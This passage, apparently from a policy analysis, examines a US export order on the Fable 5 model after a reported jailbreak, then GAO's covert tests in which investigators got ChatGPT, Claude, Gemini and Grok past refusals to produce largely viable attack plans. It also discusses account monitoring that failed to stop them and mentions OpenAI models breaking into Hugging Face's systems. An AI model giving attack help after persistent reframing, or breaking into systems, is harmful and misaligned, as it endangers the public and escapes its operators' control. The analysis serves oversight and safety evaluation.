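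A separate dispute over who could use Mythos may explain the export order better than Amazon's report does. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5's release, so Amazon's report can't have created that demand, though it may have persuaded other officials to accept it. The dispute also helps explain why the government banned foreign users, even though an American could use the jailbreak just as easily.

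Officials' treatment of other models is another reason for doubt. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, yet the government didn't restrict it. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to attack a machine with ransomware in a demonstration. That is a more serious kind of misuse than anything described in the Amazon report, but the order didn't cover that model either.

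An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This is a coherent reason to treat Fable 5 differently, because a weak safeguard matters more on a model that can do more damage. It also partly answers Anthropic's warning that the same standard would halt nearly every new model, since the standard would apply only to the most capable ones. But it means officials were responding to what Fable 5 might do after a more serious jailbreak, as well as to what Amazon had shown.

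The timing still makes it likely that Amazon's report triggered the order. Officials had held grievances against Anthropic for months but let the release go ahead, then acted within about a day of hearing from Jassy. The grievances probably made them quicker to doubt Amodei's explanations and more willing to use a drastic remedy. Internal messages from before 11 June could show whether officials had already decided to impose controls and were waiting for an opportunity.

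Officials still had some confidence in Anthropic. Within a week of the order they were working with it on rules for judging future jailbreaks, and Sacks said that the administration valued the company's technical capabilities. They seem to have doubted Anthropic's assurances that its safeguards were adequate and its willingness to withdraw a product. The official who spoke to Axios said that any model at Mythos' level or above would now have to go through the administration before release, so that the government could prepare its own defences. That demand would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, including those whose models Amazon had not reported.

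## The US Government Accountability Office's covert tests of four chatbots

On 18 November 2026, five months after the Fable 5 order, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published the results of its own jailbreak tests in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report dated 16 October. GAO audits federal agencies for Congress. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked it how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that threaten national security and the economy. GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO reported that all four chatbots gave information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

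### How GAO ran the tests

GAO chose the four platforms from survey and web traffic data, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). It used two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the power grid aimed at damaging the economy, and randomly assigned two platforms to each, so each platform was tested once, on one scenario. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, the consumer models available that spring.

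The investigators had only query access. One company reviewed more than 300 of their prompts with GAO, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). That number gives some idea of how many queries the investigators made. All four platforms refused at first, but the investigators got past the refusals with common techniques and had usable information from each platform within 12 hours.

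GAO then checked the information through its own research, site visits and interviews with experts, and called the resulting plans "largely viable". International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the outputs contained errors, including inaccurate maps. GAO changed some of its checks for safety reasons and didn't test every instruction. It assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether an attack would succeed. Its experts could still judge whether advice was sound, which the automated judges in the academic studies and FAR.AI's judge couldn't do reliably.

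### Whether monitoring stopped the investigators

Because the companies didn't know about the tests, their usual monitoring and account bans were in effect. Unlike the UK AI Security Institute's testers, who had worked with some of OpenAI's bans switched off, GAO's investigators risked losing their accounts. No company stopped them before testing ended, though International Business Times UK reports that one suspended an investigator's account afterward.

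Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories. GAO's auditors couldn't tell whether these removals were safety measures or errors. The companies could probably have found out from their own records.

Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said one company found that about a third of the 300-odd prompts had received harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third replies that steered the user towards something less harmful. The investigators therefore received roughly 100 refusals on that platform and still finished the test. Unless they spread the prompts over several accounts, the company's monitoring performed poorly. Anthropic and OpenAI both rely partly on monitoring to catch attackers whose jailbreaks take many tries.

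SpaceXAI pointed out that GAO had used paid Grok accounts based in the United States. It said these accounts are lower risk than free or foreign ones and that it moderates accounts differently. GAO's result may not apply to a free account opened abroad, but an attacker could also pay for a subscription.

### What four successes in four tests establish

GAO's tests show that each of these products, as sold in spring 2026, could give a persistent user help it had at first refused, since one success per platform is enough to establish this.

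Four tests are too few to estimate how often such an attempt succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p of success on any of the four platforms, the chance of four successes in four tests is p⁴, which equals 5% when p is about 47%. The tests therefore rule out only success rates below about 47% at the usual 95% confidence level. For a single platform, one success in one test rules out only rates below 5%. Both calculations also assume that the investigators and scenarios were typical of real attackers and their aims, which nobody has shown.

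Anthropic objected that GAO ran too few trials for statistical significance and that the tests couldn't support comparisons between platforms. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed on both points. Random assignment kept the investigators from giving a favoured company the easier scenario, but with two platforms on each scenario, a company could still have got the easier one by chance. The results wouldn't support a ranking anyway, because all four platforms failed and GAO's summary gives the same 12-hour limit for each.

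The tests also don't show whether the techniques were universal or narrow jailbreaks, because GAO tried only one scenario on each platform. A technique that got a chatbot to help with a grid attack might have failed for biological weapons, where the UK Institute had found much stronger safeguards than for other subjects.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for explosives on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't contradict GAO's findings either. FAR.AI tested later models with fixed attacks, whereas GAO's investigators could keep trying after a refusal and needed only enough help for one plan.

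According to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), Anthropic accepted that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. The company said it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any single one can fail, and adds layers to make misuse less likely. GAO's investigators got past all the layers on Claude once. This result is compatible with the layers making misuse less likely, but it doesn't support the hope that they would reliably stop it.

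### Older models

Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI replied that their models or safeguards had improved since the tests, and Anthropic described protections it had added. An OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since made considerable safety improvements (quoted in Tom's Guide, *US senator readies AI safety hearings*, 2026). GAO accepted that its results covered only the versions available at the time.

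This objection limits what the tests show about the chatbots people were using in November, but not what they show about the older versions the companies were selling to the public in the spring. More than five months passed between the spring tests and the report's release, and companies replace their models faster than that. An audit that takes this long will nearly always describe old products, so companies could make the same objection to almost any careful outside test. GAO would have to repeat the tests on current models to answer the objection.

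### The missing comparison with an internet search

Anthropic also objected that GAO had not measured uplift, meaning how much more someone can do with the chatbot than without it. GAO conceded that the details were "not novel" and that many were on the internet. But it argued that the chatbots had taken hours to complete plans that could otherwise have taken weeks or months, and that they could raise ideas not readily found through basic research.

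When Anthropic asked for a controlled comparison, GAO replied that one would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation. Its claim about weeks and months remains an estimate because GAO timed the work with a chatbot but had no group doing the same work without one.

A proper comparison would randomly divide people of similar experience into two groups with the same scenario and deadline. One group would have ordinary internet search, and the other would also have a chatbot. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If both groups did equally well in the same time, the chatbot's failure to refuse would have added little danger. The investigators' experience makes this comparison more important, because people who already know how to research an attack may need less than 12 hours with a search engine, or may get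 more from a chatbot than a novice would.

The missing comparison doesn't affect whether the safeguards worked, because Google's policy forbids users from generating content that enables dangerous activities, with no exception for information available elsewhere. But how much an attacker gains matters a great deal to anyone deciding how urgently to act, and the severity frameworks drafted after the Fable 5 order give it the most weight. GAO said the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, a qualification Hassan left out when she said a terrorist could log on and have a "concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours.

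### What the chatbots contributed to the plans

OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. GAO pointed to additional information in its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. It added that its purpose was to examine how people could misuse commercial AI.

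OpenAI's complaint has some merit. MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience. So an expert who judges a plan viable may be approving a part that an investigator supplied. In that case, the verdict supports the claim that an experienced person with a chatbot can produce a viable plan, but not the stronger claim that the chatbot can produce one for a novice. GAO could resolve this by having experts mark the source of each important step and grade the chatbot's contributions separately.

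OpenAI's way of counting also has a weakness, because an attacker may need only one or two bad answers. The company reviewed 325 responses and said that three, or about 0.9%, fell short of its policies. If each message had an independent 0.9% chance of getting such a response, a user who sent 325 messages would get at least one about 95% of the time. OpenAI could therefore correctly report that ChatGPT handled 99% of the requests properly while GAO correctly reported that its only test of ChatGPT had succeeded.

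Counting responses one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over a conversation, because ten answers may each comply with the company's policy but together help with an attack. GAO judged the assembled information, so it could catch this. The figure of three covers only the responses that OpenAI considered failures, and OpenAI had an interest in a low count.

### OpenAI's replay on GPT-6 Astra

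OpenAI also sent the requests behind the 325 responses to GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. The company reported that Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, and that it refused the prompts behind the three deficient responses. International Business Times UK notes that OpenAI did this assessment itself and that GAO's report contains no independent check of it.

A company can run a regression test like this within days of learning about a failure. If Astra had answered the three prompts as the old model did, OpenAI would have known at once that the weakness remained.

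A pass is much weaker evidence. If Astra had a 63% chance of failing on each of the three prompts, it would still refuse all three 5% of the time, so three refusals alone rule out very little. Repeating each prompt many times would narrow the range of plausible failure rates, but only for those three prompts.

Conversations are also hard to replay faithfully because a person chooses each message in response to the last reply. If a company keeps the old model's replies and asks the new model only for the next one, the new model continues a conversation that it might have stopped earlier. If the company instead lets the new model reply throughout, the later messages respond to things the new model didn't say. Neither method reproduces what an investigator would have done after Astra's first refusal.

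In GAO's original tests, all four chatbots refused at first, and the investigators changed their approach until they got what they wanted. A replay of only the opening requests would have given all four a good score. Sending Astra the investigators' old messages can't show whether they would have got past its refusals with another hour of work or failed altogether.

The replay also tests a very unlikely threat, because GAO withheld its prompts and few people outside GAO and OpenAI could send exactly the same ones. OpenAI could have found these conversations in its logs, and if it trained Astra on them, the pass means even less.

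A pass on one model may not carry over to the next, either. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which says the company adjusted refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Thezvi adds that this partly mitigated the problem. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that. The regressions show that a newer model isn't automatically harder to jailbreak, which weakens the companies' objection about older models.

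In a stronger test, GAO's investigators would get another 12 hours to try the same scenario on the current model, again without telling OpenAI which accounts they were using. If they failed, that would be good evidence that the company had improved its defences against people like them.

### Anthropic's request and the withheld methods

OpenAI could replay the requests, but Anthropic told GAO that it couldn't verify the findings. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, asked GAO in an October letter for any further detail it could share, so that the company could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes the letter. The published accounts don't explain why OpenAI had the requests and Anthropic needed more detail.

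GAO withheld the prompts and techniques from the public because they could help others repeat the experiments. It also did not disclose which chatbot produced which results. Walsh said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the work, and that keeping quiet would have been like "putting your head in the sand".

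GAO had good reason to keep its techniques secret, since they had just worked on four of the most widely used chatbots. But the secrecy means outsiders have to trust GAO's account much as they have to trust a company's internal tests. They can't check whether the prompts were realistic, how much the investigators already knew, or whether another expert would have judged the replies harmful. Because the results are anonymous, readers also can't compare a company's reply with what its own chatbot did.

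The risk that others will copy the methods is a weaker reason to withhold them from the companies than from the public. FAR.AI gave developers an unredacted report before it published its comparison. Anthropic can't repair a weakness that it can't reproduce, and it may not be able to find the conversations in its logs without knowing which accounts GAO used. But a company that receives the exact prompts can train its model to refuse them and then report that the model refused when the prompts were rerun.

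CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, could act as an intermediary. It could hold the full set of prompts, watch the companies repeat the tests, and try variations the companies had not seen. It already has testing agreements with major developers, so GAO would not have to publish anything.

### The response in Congress

GAO made no recommendations. According to FedScoop, Walsh explained in a GAO video interview that GAO normally advises government agencies, while this report reviewed private companies' products. He saw the results as evidence that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them".

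Hassan responded on the day of the release. She was due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee when the new Congress met in January 2027, and she promised that one of its first hearings would be on AI safety. She also called for companies to strengthen safeguards before releasing models, update them regularly, and report illegal activity to law enforcement. According to FedScoop, she would look into requiring more rigorous safety testing. FedScoop and CBS News quote no other member of Congress on the findings.

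Other members of Congress had acted on related worries before the report came out. In November 2025 the House passed a bill by Representative August Pfluger that would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess each year how terrorist groups use generative AI. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats* (2026) says he asked GAO in March 2026 for a separate review of AI-enabled terrorism. MeriTalk's *Rep Pfluger warns of AI threat seeks GAO probe* reported that GAO had accepted but was still waiting for staff to become free. The Office of Sen. Rick Scott's *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations* announced a Senate version of the bill. These proposals concern how terrorists use AI and don't call for tests of developers' safeguards.

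Homeland Security officials had also shown lawmakers models with their refusals removed, and Representative Gabe Evans told Politico afterwards that these models had answered dangerous questions, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The demonstration could alarm a legislator as much as GAO's report could, but it gave no evidence of how hard it is to get past refusals that are still in place.

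Hassan's response meets part of the test for a change in trust. She cited the finding and proposed requirements that would make the government rely less on companies' own assurances. All four products had failed, and she treated the four companies alike, as one would expect if the result mattered to her. By contrast, officials in the DeepSeek case acted against R1 but ignored Llama's nearly identical score. Rivalry with China can't explain Hassan's response, because GAO tested only American products.

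But she had asked for the inquiry before anyone knew the result, and the audit began almost a year before its release. She had also submitted a statement to a September 2023 hearing on technology and national security, recorded in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). A senator who asks for an investigation of how people could misuse commercial AI probably already doubts that the companies' safeguards are enough. Her new position as committee chair also lets her call hearings that she couldn't call before. And that summer, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, which gave any senator a reason to hold a hearing on AI safety.

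The result could still have changed how strongly she felt. If all four chatbots had refused for 12 hours, she would have had much less reason to say the threat was "no longer theoretical". Her public statements can't show whether the finding made her doubt the companies more or confirmed what she already believed.

GAO's own approach had also changed. A 2024 GAO report described how developers test their models for vulnerabilities and the limits of those tests. Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy transparency issues in commercial generative AI development* shows that GAO already knew then that users could get past a refusal by reframing a request. Two years later, GAO tested the products itself and kept the tests secret from the companies. It began testing at Hassan's request and before it had any findings, so the findings can't have caused the change. Earlier jailbreak research may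 have contributed, since GAO used techniques that were already common.
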